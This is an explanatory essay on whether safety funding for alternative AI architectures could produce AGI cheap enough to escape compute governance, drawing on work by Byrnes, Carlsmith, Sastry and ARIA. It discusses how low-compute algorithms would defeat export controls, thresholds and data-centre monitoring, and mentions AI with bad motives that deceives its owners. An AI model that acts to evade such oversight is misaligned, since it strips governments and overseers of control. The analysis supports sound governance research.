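# Funding alternative AI architectures as a safety hedge, and the risk of AGI that needs too little compute to govern

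## Compute-based rules and the worry about alternative architectures

The best-known AI systems today are large neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers that developers tune using enormous quantities of text. Some people doubt that anyone will learn to make these systems safe, and they fund other designs that they hope will be easier to understand or control. This research is a safety hedge, or insurance in case the dominant kind of AI never becomes safe. The term "alternative architectures" covers any AI design or learning method other than large neural networks trained on text.

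Funding alternative architectures as a safety hedge could help remove one of the few practical means of slowing or steering AI. Governments that want some control over advanced AI have often focused on hardware, because large neural networks need so much of it. If a different design reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and do nearly any intellectual task a capable human can) on a tiny fraction of that hardware, a government could monitor every large data centre in the world and still miss it.

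### Counting computation

Compute is computing power, and it is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. This is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is a rate, measured in FLOP per second.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, and the paper assumes that a real training run achieves 30% of that, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, the same training would take more than 2,000 years on one chip, or about eleven weeks on 10,000 chips. It would cost roughly $100 million at the paper's assumed rental price of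 $5.60 per chip per hour.

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The world uses more AI compute in total to run models than to train them, because so many people use them at once, but a single copy needs so little that it is hard to regulate. The files for the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, and anyone who has them can copy them. Once a dangerous model exists, containing it means finding every small cluster that could run it. Preventing the training run is much easier, so most compute-based rules apply to training.

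The line between training a model and running it has become less sharp. Current "reasoning" models answer better when they compute for longer on each question, so part of their capability now comes from compute used after training. Barnett notes that if this kind of scaling became dangerous, governments might have to monitor how models are run too, although large amounts of this computation may still need large clusters.

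### Why chips and not ideas

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, along with skilled people to combine them. Sastry and colleagues compare these inputs on four properties that make a thing governable:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability: can outsiders see it? | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludability: can its holder keep others from using it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
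| Quantifiability: can anyone measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration: do few firms provide it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Compute scores highly because it is physical. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The building that houses it needs permits and a large power connection, and satellites can photograph the site. Two users cannot have the same chip at the same time, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect it. Chthe speeds of chips are measurable, so an inspector who can count the chips in a cluster can estimate what it can train. Very few firms make these chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design, Taiwan's TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only ASML produced.

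Algorithms are much harder to control than compute. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it for free, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Talent is also hard to regulate, because rules about skilled people raise civil liberties concerns and nobody has a good way to measure talent.

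Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling, counting or monitoring chips and the computation done on them. Its rules fall into three families:

- Export controls forbid the sale of the most advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to certain countries or buyers, as US rules of October 2022 did for Chinese organisations.
- Compute thresholds attach legal duties, or in some proposals a ban, to any model whose training compute exceeds a set number of FLOP; the EU's AI Act contains one, and so did a US executive order that the Trump administration revoked in January 2025.
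- Monitoring of data centres means that owners and cloud companies report who uses large numbers of chips, while officials check the reports against billing records, power consumption or inspections.

These families are at very different stages. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. The strict monitoring that an international treaty would need is still mostly at the proposal stage.

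### The shared premise

All three families assume that dangerous AI needs a great deal of compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) traces export controls to the assumption that AI capabilities depend mainly on scale. It adds that scaling made the field easier to regulate because developers had to gather scarce chips and energy in places where officials could track them. Barnett divides the assumption behind thresholds into two conditions, that training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and that any model someone can train below the threshold is harmless. Neither condition would hold if AGI could be built with little enough compute.

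Evidence supported the premise. Compute for training notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010, growing some 350 million-fold in thirteen years, and developers paid for it because it produced better systems. Researchers have also found that, for a given design, a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute increases, roughly following a power law. They call such relationships scaling laws. The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a similar lesson from the longer history of AI, in which simple methods that could use more computation repeatedly outperformed methods that had researchers' own knowledge built in.

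But this evidence comes only from deep learning, the family of methods based on many-layered neural networks. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this focus "biases our analysis toward the conclusion that compute is important". They defend it by arguing that deep learning dominates both current products and policy debate. That is a fair defence for a paper about present policy, but it leaves open how much compute a different kind of AI would need.

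Advocates of compute governance don't expect it to last forever either. Sastry and colleagues write that better algorithms, cheaper chips and training spread over several sites make AI somewhat less governable every year. The 80,000 Hours interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, from the time of GPT-4, suggests that in a decade or two a home computer might be able to handle training that once required a supercomputer. Heim, a lead author on the 2024 paper, described compute governance as a way to gain time. The worry is that safety funding for alternative architectures could make that time much shorter.

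### Kinds of alternative architecture

Some researchers try to copy how the brain learns. The most relevant example here is brain-like AGI, safety researcher Steven Byrnes's term for AGI that uses the same kinds of learning algorithm as the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as about 100 million repeating units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns vision, language and science. Nobody knows how that algorithm works, but Byrnes thinks somebody will eventually find out and write it as ordinary software.

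Other researchers keep neural networks but change the algorithm inside them. Current language models use a design called the transformer, which relates each word to the words before it. Mamba, a newer design, reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, which reduces computation on long documents. Such designs are still similar to the transformers they would replace. One reader's reply to *Foom and Doom 1* lists Mamba among several designs that match the transformer but don't clearly surpass it.

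Non-neural systems differ most from mainstream AI architectures. A symbolic program works on explicit statements and rules. For example, a classical planner receives a description of the possible actions and their effects, then searches for a sequence that leads to the goal. In a probabilistic program, the programmer describes how the data might have been produced, leaving the uncertain quantities open, and the computer works out which values would best explain the observed data. People can read the rules of such systems directly, which is much of their appeal for safety. Sastry and colleagues also name classical planning as a technique that needs less compute than deep learning.

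All of these run on ordinary chips. New kinds of hardware, such as chips that imitate neurons or compute with light, raise a separate problem because they change the resources each operation needs, whereas an alternative architecture changes how many operations the job takes.

The compute-equivalent gain measures that change. It is the training compute an old method needs divided by the training compute a new method needs for the same performance. If the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 10²⁴, the gain is 10. If a second improvement worth a factor of 3 works equally well on top of the first, the gains multiply to 30 and the requirement falls to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

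The gain can vary with the size of the training run. A method might cut compute by a factor of 2 in a small experiment and by a factor of 200 in a run that costs a hundred million dollars. Such a method is a scale-dependent improvement, and a small laboratory that tried it would see little of its value. The gain is also undefined when the old method can never reach the performance in question. Byrnes believes that large language models can never reach AGI, by which he means a system that could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. He therefore compares amounts of compute directly, and guesses that the right algorithm would reach AGI with a thousand times less training compute than developers were spending on language models in 2022.

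### The worry in five claims

Byrnes states the worry most plainly. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could train a human-level AGI from scratch, that tens of thousands of actors worldwide could therefore do it once the method was known, and that the researchers looking for the method often present their work as a contribution to safety. For the argument to apply to a funder's decision, five separate claims must all hold.

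1. A far cheaper route to AGI exists. Ordinary progress is not enough for this claim. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms already cut the compute for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, and he lists a dramatically more efficient new paradigm as a separate and more speculative possibility. The single gaming GPU is an extreme case. A route that needed a few hundred data-centre chips would be a milder one, and would defeat some rules while leaving others in force.

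2. The research that safety funders support would find that route. Plenty of alternative architectures may lead nowhere near AGI, and a project can aim at a narrow tool from the start. Byrnes's charge is against people who want to get past the limits of language models and who describe the work in terms of "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He thinks most of them are sincere and mistaken.

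3. Safety money makes a difference to when the discovery happens, or to who makes it. If a company would have found the same algorithm in the same month, the grant did no damage. Commercial incentives to save compute are already very strong, as Sastry and colleagues remark, since a better algorithm stretches every chip that a developer owns. Against this, Byrnes believes that the way to AGI runs through researchers who play with toy models and publish the results, and in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) he found it plausible that a start-up or a university group would get there first. In so small a field a modest grant could count for a lot.

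4. The result reaches actors whom nobody monitors. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two things that happen when efficiency rises. More actors can afford a given capability, which is the access effect, and those with the most compute reach higher capability than before, which is the performance effect. Large developers might therefore stay ahead even while the method spreads. How far this reassures depends on whether the danger lies in an AI's absolute ability or in its rank. Byrnes says absolute ability: a system that can design a pandemic can do so whether or not a better system exists elsewhere. Capability can also slip out of sight by other paths, and *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) names small models, hidden models and decentralised training among them.

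5. The rules cannot adapt in time. Legislators can lower a threshold, and inspectors can turn to smaller clusters. Governments could also adopt a research restriction, a rule that limits research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs; the regime that Barnett analyses includes one. Each of these steps takes time, and some have a floor. If one consumer GPU were enough, Barnett writes, compute-based governance would probably become infeasible. Byrnes expects no more than two years, and possibly none, between the moment when the new method still looks irrelevant and the arrival of AI far beyond human ability.

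The argument needs every claim to be true, so moderate doubt about each adds up quickly. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up with about 33% for the whole argument. At 50% each, the result is about 3%. The estimates have to be conditional because the claims are related. For example, a method that runs on a gaming PC is more likely to spread, and harder to write rules for, than one that needs a warehouse of computers. The consequences also depend on which claim is false. If safety funding makes no difference, a low-compute route to AGI could still make compute governance unworkable, but the funders would not have contributed to it.

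A funder who accepted all five claims would still have to decide whether the safety benefit outweighs the risk. An architecture that made AGI reliably safe might be worth having even if nobody could control who used it, but one that was only a little easier to inspect probably would not be. The safer designs may also not be the ones that need little compute. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need far less compute than language models and to be far harder to make safe, and he studies it because he thinks someone will build it regardless. Another reader who replied to *Foom and Doom 1* objected that there are many possible successors to today's AI and that some are safer than others. If that is right, funders have to weigh the benefit against the risk for each project separately.

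## Why people fund alternative architectures for safety

People fund alternative architectures partly because nobody can read a language model's billions of numbers as a list of beliefs or aims, so developers learn whether the finished model is safe mostly by testing it. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out that testers find only the problems they think to look for, and believe that people are learning to build powerful AI faster than they are learning to predict how it will fail.

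Other researchers are working on ways to see inside neural networks and shape their aims, and they may succeed. Funding alternative architectures is a hedge against their failure. A funder who puts the chance of that failure at one in three thinks people may well have to choose between building something they can't control and giving up on advanced AI. A design with readable parts, provable limits or human-like motives would give them another choice, and might make a ban on the dangerous kind easier to accept. A few tens of millions of pounds is a small cost for such a hedge, even if most of the projects fail.

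An alternative architecture works as a hedge only if people would use it. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, argues that a company that builds an AGI without long-range goals, for safety's sake, will lose to a less careful competitor whose AGI has them. Any replacement for language models faces the same competitive pressure, so it has to be roughly as capable as they are. This pushes funders towards more capable architectures, and so towards the risk of an AGI that needs too little compute to govern.

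Some research avoids this pull because its results would be useful even if the researchers never built a capable learning algorithm of their own. A useful test for any programme is to ask what has to exist before it can improve safety. A programme that needs only a reward function, a proof checker or a tool for inspecting networks can succeed without giving anyone a new route to AGI. If it needs a system that can do a language model's job, the safety benefit arrives together with the risk.

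### Human social instincts

Byrnes's programme is the clearest example of safety research that doesn't have to build capability. He is aiming for an AGI that wants to stay under human control, or at least cares about people for their own sake.

His plan relies on dividing the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and cerebellum and, by his rough estimate, makes up 96% of the human brain. It does almost nothing useful at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved reflexes and drives encoded in the genome. It also supplies the rewards that the rest of the brain learns from, marking pain as bad and food as good when you're hungry.

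Programmers who train AI by reinforcement learning write something similar, called a reward function. This code scores what happens and is separate from the code that learns. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have a slot for such a function, and he thinks most functions people might put there would make the AGI indifferent to human welfare. He argues that good motives don't appear without help, since DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, with its reward set permanently to zero, would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. Human compassion must therefore come from somewhere in the brain's reward function. If neuroscientists worked out which signals in the hypothalamus give rise to it, programmers could write an edited version for a machine.

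None of this requires anyone to know how the cortex learns. In Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Byrnes says that he concentrates on the parts of the brain that matter a great deal for alignment and not much for building AGI. He is careful about the other parts. When the host asked what limits today's models, he declined to go into detail, on the grounds that he was either wrong, in which case there was no point, or right, in which case he might be helping people to build AGI. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute once kept a research programme closed out of a similar concern.)

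The separation isn't perfect. Many scientists reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker among his opponents, along with Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind with probabilistic programs. If evolution built some social understanding into the cortex, nobody can fully explain compassion without explaining part of the cortex. And even in Byrnes's account, a reward becomes a motive only through learning. To predict what a reward function will produce, he has to describe the learner at least in outline, as a system that builds a model of the world, plans with it and learns to predict reward. That outline has been public for years and is far from a working algorithm, so it probably reveals little that would help someone build one.

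The drawback of this caution is that nobody can test the reward function on the learner until somebody builds it. Byrnes also doesn't have a reward function to offer yet. Neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting, and he expects similar groups in humans, but he calls the design of a safe reward function an open problem.

Byrnes's programme costs only about as much as one researcher. A grant supported his work from 2021, and since 2022 the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation, has employed him to do what he describes as mostly independent reading and research.

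### Learning from the brain

Mineault, who works at the Amaranth Foundation, and fourteen co-authors wrote a much broader roadmap, partly for people who fund AI safety. They assess eight ways neuroscience might help, and they say they prefer approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability".

The roadmap describes safety with a scheme that DeepMind published in 2018. Robustness means a system copes with inputs unlike any it has seen, or fails gracefully. Specification means it does what people meant, not merely what they said. Assurance means people can check whether it is working as they intended. The roadmap adds a fourth label, simulation, for projects that would copy a whole mind in the hope of getting all three properties at once. The last two columns below apply the test of what has to exist first, which the roadmap does not use to sort the proposals.

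| Proposal | Intended benefit | What has to exist first | Capable new learner needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Robustness | Accurate models of vision and other senses | No |
| Fine-tune AI on brain recordings | Specification, robustness | Recordings, plus existing networks | No |
| Infer what the brain rewards | Specification | A description of the reward function | No |
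| Use neuroscience methods to inspect AI | Assurance | Tools for existing networks | No |
| Simulate animals with brains and bodies | Simulation | A simulated animal that behaves intelligently | Yes |
| Simulate brains cell by cell | Simulation | A working simulated brain | Yes |
| Build better cognitive architectures | Simulation, assurance | A general model of the mind | Yes |
| Train AI through evolution's stages | Specification | Agents that progress from movement to social life | Yes |

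The last proposal in the table shows how closely safety and capability can be tied. Its backers would train agents first to move, then to hunt and escape, then to cooperate, roughly the order animals evolved these abilities. They hope the agents would end up sharing basic social mechanisms with people, as dogs do, and call this "AI domestication".

The roadmap uses a toy calculation to show why the idea might work. Suppose that finding a good design takes 20 yes-or-no choices. Someone searching blindly may have to try 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. If four evenly spaced intermediate designs are known, the search splits into five stretches of four choices each. Each stretch has 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so the total is 5 × 16 = 80. In general, splitting *N* choices into *k* equal stretches cuts the number of combinations from 2ᴺ to *k* × 2ᴺᐟᵏ.

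The roadmap acknowledges that this vastly simplifies real training, and that a developer would have to know good intermediate stages beforehand. Still, the toy model reduces the search by a factor of more than ten thousand. If anything like this held in practice, a proposal meant to make AI safer would also let developers build capable AI with far less compute.

Whole brain emulation, the most ambitious form of cell-by-cell simulation, is meant to produce an AI with human values by copying a human brain into software. People could reason about such a mind as they reason about one another, and if it failed, it might fail in familiar ways. Researchers would first map the connectome, the full wiring diagram of the brain's neurons, then measure how each type of cell and connection behaves, and finally run the simulation.

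Mapping a human brain would be an enormous task on its own. At the fastest rate that Mineault and colleagues cite, four electron microscopes could image a cubic millimetre of brain in five weeks. A human brain has about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, so finishing within a decade would take some 50,000 microscopes. Most of the cost comes afterwards, when people correct the software's tracing of each neuron. For a mouse, that work would take 300,000 to a million person-years. Scaled up by volume, the cost of a human connectome made this way would be $20 trillion to $59 trillion. A newer method labels each neuron with a molecular barcode so that software can tell neighbours apart. Nobody has yet shown that this removes the need for human correction. If it does, a human map for under $1 billion could be possible within ten years, according to the roadmap.

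A detailed emulation would also need a lot of compute. Existing simulations of 30,000 to 50,000 detailed neurons use about 500 processor-core-hours for each simulated second. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at that rate simulating one second of its activity would take around a billion core-hours. Simpler models, which treat each neuron as a single point, need far less compute, and researchers have already run them at the scale of a human brain. Nobody knows how much detail a mind requires, but rules about data centres could easily cover a detailed emulation.

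The knowledge an emulation project gathers along the way is harder to contain. A wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain, because connections between neurons change with experience, and Mineault and colleagues call the rules of that change perhaps the most important thing still missing. Those rules are the brain's learning algorithm, or a large part of it. Somebody who had them could write a much simpler program that learns the same way, without copying a brain, and run it on whatever hardware it needed. That program would not inherit the scanned person's motives. On Byrnes's account, it would care about whatever its programmers rewarded.

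Humans may also be a poor model to copy. The roadmap acknowledges that people wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and that a naive copy would reproduce all of this. It recommends copying selected traits, such as robust perception and cooperation. That is sensible, but selecting traits requires knowing how they work, and literal emulation was attractive because it seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

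Even the proposals that need no new learner could easily arrive too late if they depend on brain data. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the roadmap puts the doubling time of AI compute at six to ten months.

### Mathematical guarantees

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, at £59 million, is the largest of the four programmes with a published budget. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds high-risk research. It hoped the programme would produce mathematical proof that an AI system would stay within stated limits.

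Such a proof has three components. The first is a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid. The second is a specification of what counts as acceptable, such as a limit on how much a controller may raise the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing. The third is a certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification when acting on the modelled grid. One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If it falls from every state the system can be in, the system must settle down.

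Certificates can be very hard to find but quite easy to check, and the programme depends on this difference. An untrusted AI can search for them, because a small, trusted checking program will reject a bad proof regardless of its source.

In ARIA's original 2024 plan, powerful AI would act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" of this kind. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning for it, under strict governance and security requirements, but cancelled that part in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who founded the programme, explains that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He believed that many of the abilities the non-profit was meant to develop would soon exist anyway, and thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no team.

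ARIA has since made Dalrymple a technical adviser and put Nora Ammann in charge. In May 2026, Ammann published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, moving the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Another reason she gives for the change is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. Its tool-building work is fully funded, including 22 projects on the underlying theory. On the applications side, ARIA reviews proposals every quarter and expects to support only a few.

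After these changes, Safeguarded AI no longer has to build capability. It has stopped developing its own machine learning, and it isn't really an alternative architecture either, since frontier models will write the proofs. Its work may still make other AI systems more capable. ARIA will give the toolkit away, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train on it because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of test cases. But that would mostly make large models better at formal reasoning, which does little for someone with a single gaming computer. Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" is probably the closest of the 22 theory projects to a theory of learning itself.

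What remains is only partial insurance against misaligned AGI. A proof covers a mathematical model, which can differ from reality, though this matters less for software. In HACMS, an American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration, a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, is in the same tradition. But nobody knows how to write a comparable specification for "does not deceive its owners". Ammann herself says that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. She also lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, and a hedge against large neural networks going wrong would ideally not depend on that.

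### Readable designs

A cognitive architecture is a formal theory of how a mind stores knowledge, updates it and decides what to do. It appeals to people concerned with safety because it has separate modules with clear connections between them, so engineers can examine each one by itself. In the roadmap's chapter on the subject, researchers from the institute Basis and several universities also argue that people learn quickly and explore safely partly because they make good default assumptions, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight, and that a machine that made the same assumptions would behave more predictably.

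Experts have built such systems by hand for decades, and each covers only a few laboratory tasks. The chapter proposes collecting human behaviour on a wide range of tasks and training models to learn the assumptions behind it. The result would be three linked foundation models (large networks trained on broad data), one each for behaviour, cognition and inference. This might well work better than building by hand, but it puts large trained networks back inside a design whose appeal was that people could read it. An engineer could inspect what passes between the modules but would still have trouble understanding what happens inside them.

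The chapter's contributors look for tasks on which people clearly beat AI, because a gap suggests that the AI lacks a useful assumption. One of their examples was ARC, a set of visual puzzles about abstract patterns. That gap has nearly closed. "Claude Opus 5" (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. As with the machine learning work that ARIA cancelled, mainstream systems gained the missing ability before the alternative was ready.

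In 2023 Conjecture, a venture-funded London company, proposed a stricter kind of readable design, which it called cognitive emulation. Its founders wanted systems that reason in steps a person can follow and whose abilities stay within limits the designers know beforehand. To draft a business plan, for instance, such a system would break the job into many small questions, answer as many as possible with ordinary code, and record each answer for a supervisor to check.

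The amount of compute cognitive emulation needs depends on what the system uses to answer questions. If it uses existing language models, it needs no new learning algorithm, but somebody still has to carry out a large training run. If the designers replaced those models with an explicit method of reasoning that worked just as well, they would have found a capable algorithm that needs little compute, and a readable algorithm is especially easy to copy. Limits on the system's abilities are also harder to maintain than to design, because anyone who gets the source code can try to remove them.

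Byrnes doubts that readability would be enough even if someone achieved it. A brain-like AGI would have a model of the world with millions of unlabelled entries, some as hard to put into words as a charming salesperson's instincts. It would keep learning, so people would have to keep pausing it to study it, and a rival who never paused would get ahead. Because of these difficulties, he thinks it hardly matters whether such a system is easier to read than a language model. His argument is strongest against systems that learn continually. It is weaker against a fixed program with a few hundred rules, but nobody has made such a program do what a language model does.

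### The charge of safety branding

According to Byrnes, nearly everyone he can name who is looking for something more powerful than language models presents this capability work as safety work. They describe it with words such as "robustness", and *Foom & Doom 1* adds "adaptability" to the list. He worries that campaigns against AI make this worse, because most of them target language models in particular. A researcher with a rival design can tell the campaigners that he dislikes language models too, and that they are "on the same team". Byrnes expects such researchers to persuade their friends, colleagues and government regulators.

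Byrnes gives better evidence for the first half of the charge than for the second. He supports the first with several examples of researchers using these words, some from his own arguments with them. The examples show that the habit exists, but the estimate of "almost everyone" is his own impression of a field he watches closely. The second half is mostly a prediction. He explains how a campaign could end up helping the researchers he fears, but he gives no example of this happening.

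Researchers can reasonably call robustness a safety property, because a system that handles unfamiliar situations well is safer than one that doesn't, though it is also more capable. The cognitive architecture chapter's stated goal is AI that is "qualitatively safer and more capable than those available today". Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that brain-inspired AI research has mostly pursued capability, and they present safety without much added capability as a niche the field could fill.

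People disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. Robustness helps if the danger is a system that misreads the world, such as a self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian in an odd costume. Byrnes mainly fears a competent system with bad motives, which robustness would make more dangerous. People also disagree about how much has to be settled in advance. Byrnes wrote a public response to Dileep George, who works on brain-inspired AI, about whether researchers can deal with AGI's dangers as they arise. People who think this is possible have little reason to hold back a promising algorithm.

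Even sympathetic readers can miss the distinction between safe and dangerous brain research. Mineault and colleagues call Byrnes's programme a "valuable synthesis" and accurately report that he wants to reverse-engineer human social drives. But they also say he recommends studying the learning algorithms that shape the adult brain. Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he desperately hopes the people trying to work out the cortex's algorithm will keep failing, at least until there is a much better plan for making the result safe.

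## How little compute the human brain suggests AGI could need

Nobody knows the cortex's algorithm, but researchers can estimate how many FLOP per second the brain's computation is equivalent to. If an estimate is right, a computer of that speed would be fast enough for AGI, provided somebody had the right program to run on it. The belief that AGI could need very little compute is based mostly on these estimates.

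### Counting spikes

Byrnes builds his estimate on an earlier one in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for that report while working at the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy.

His main method counts signals between neurons. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which reaches other neurons through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith multiplies three numbers:

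FLOP per second = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

He assumes the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses and a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, although many earlier authors assumed about 100. He uses the lower rate mainly because faster firing would take too much energy. A 2003 study by Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

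The third number is the hardest to estimate. When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program could treat that as one addition, so Carlsmith's low figure is 1 FLOP per spike. His high figure is 100, which allows for changes in a spike's effect over several milliseconds and for things he may have missed. Multiplying the low figures together gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

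Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does. He gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

Modeling the brain also means computing when each neuron fires, which could take more compute than modeling the synapses. One simple model of a neuron takes 5 to 13 FLOP for every millisecond it simulates, whether or not any spikes arrive. For the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons, that comes to between 5 × 10¹⁴ and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model would bring the total to about 10¹⁷. Artificial networks trained to imitate single neurons need so much computation that a whole brain of them would take 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, though Carlsmith treats the ones based on the retina as weak evidence.

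These estimates describe how much compute would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not how few a better engineer could use. Chess programs show how large the gap can be between what a brain has and what a task requires. By Byrnes's estimate, a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play far better than any human, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Carlsmith, thinks the human brain is better suited to science than to chess, but that nobody knows how much better. He also expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible.

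Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has plenty of memory and can read it quickly, and that the software exists. He warns repeatedly that the software "may be very hard to create".

### Byrnes's lower figure

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes takes the low end of each of the same three numbers. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses because he traces the higher count partly to an unexplained number in a talk. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. He assumes a spike takes 1 FLOP, citing a model in which a neuron combines its inputs with little more than logical ANDs and ORs. Multiplying the three gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and he allows for up to 10¹⁴.

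He would then divide by roughly another 100, a figure he says he is "stating without justification", though he does explain why there should be some saving. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them, which takes vastly longer. Simulating neurons is like simulating the calculator. A programmer who understood what the neurons were computing could program that computation directly.

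Byrnes later added a real example, the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Yet imperfect imitations that played the same games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Perfect imitation therefore needed a processor about a hundred times faster than adequate imitation did.

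That is the same factor Byrnes guesses for the brain, but nobody has measured it there. The reduction might also have to offset the compute needed for firing decisions, which his count leaves out. Even the simple model of a neuron would need 5 to 13 times his upper figure. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021), he gives an example of how a program could avoid that compute. Some circuits of about 30 neurons send a wave of activity repeatedly around a loop, and one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace the whole circuit. Nobody knows how much of the cortex has a shortcut like this, because nobody knows what most of it calculates.

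Byrnes leaves the factor of 100 out of his main estimate, 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which he calls a very conservative upper bound. Any saving from that factor is therefore a margin for error. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia was selling when he wrote, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, nearly as much. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card could run an AGI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By AGI he means a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He allows three years after the method becomes widely known for people to make it efficient.

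Other estimates are much higher. In January 2023, the median forecast from 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that a human-level AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second five years after it was first demonstrated. Byrnes suspects they were imagining scaled-up versions of today's methods. That explanation doesn't apply to ARIA's David Dalrymple, who argued on X for 1,000 FLOP per second per synapse. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range.

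### How much the brain has to store

A fast chip is little use if data reaches it too slowly. The RTX 4090 can read about 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so it has to use each byte in about 80 operations to run at full speed. The brain avoids this problem because its synapses both store information and compute with it. If an AGI needed one byte for every human synapse, it would need 100 terabytes of memory, and the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes.

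Byrnes argues that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He starts with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which he thinks would fit into about 100 gigabytes. He guesses that it contains 100 times more grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge than any person has, so one person's knowledge of this kind would fill about 1 gigabyte. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. That is one-thousandth of a bit per synapse, and the card could read all of it 100 times per second.

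Most synapses would then do something other than store separate facts. Byrnes suggests that the brain may need a thousand synapses for a piece of knowledge it uses in a thousand different calculations. He also thinks that most of what people know is inactive at any moment, since they often need a hint to remember something.

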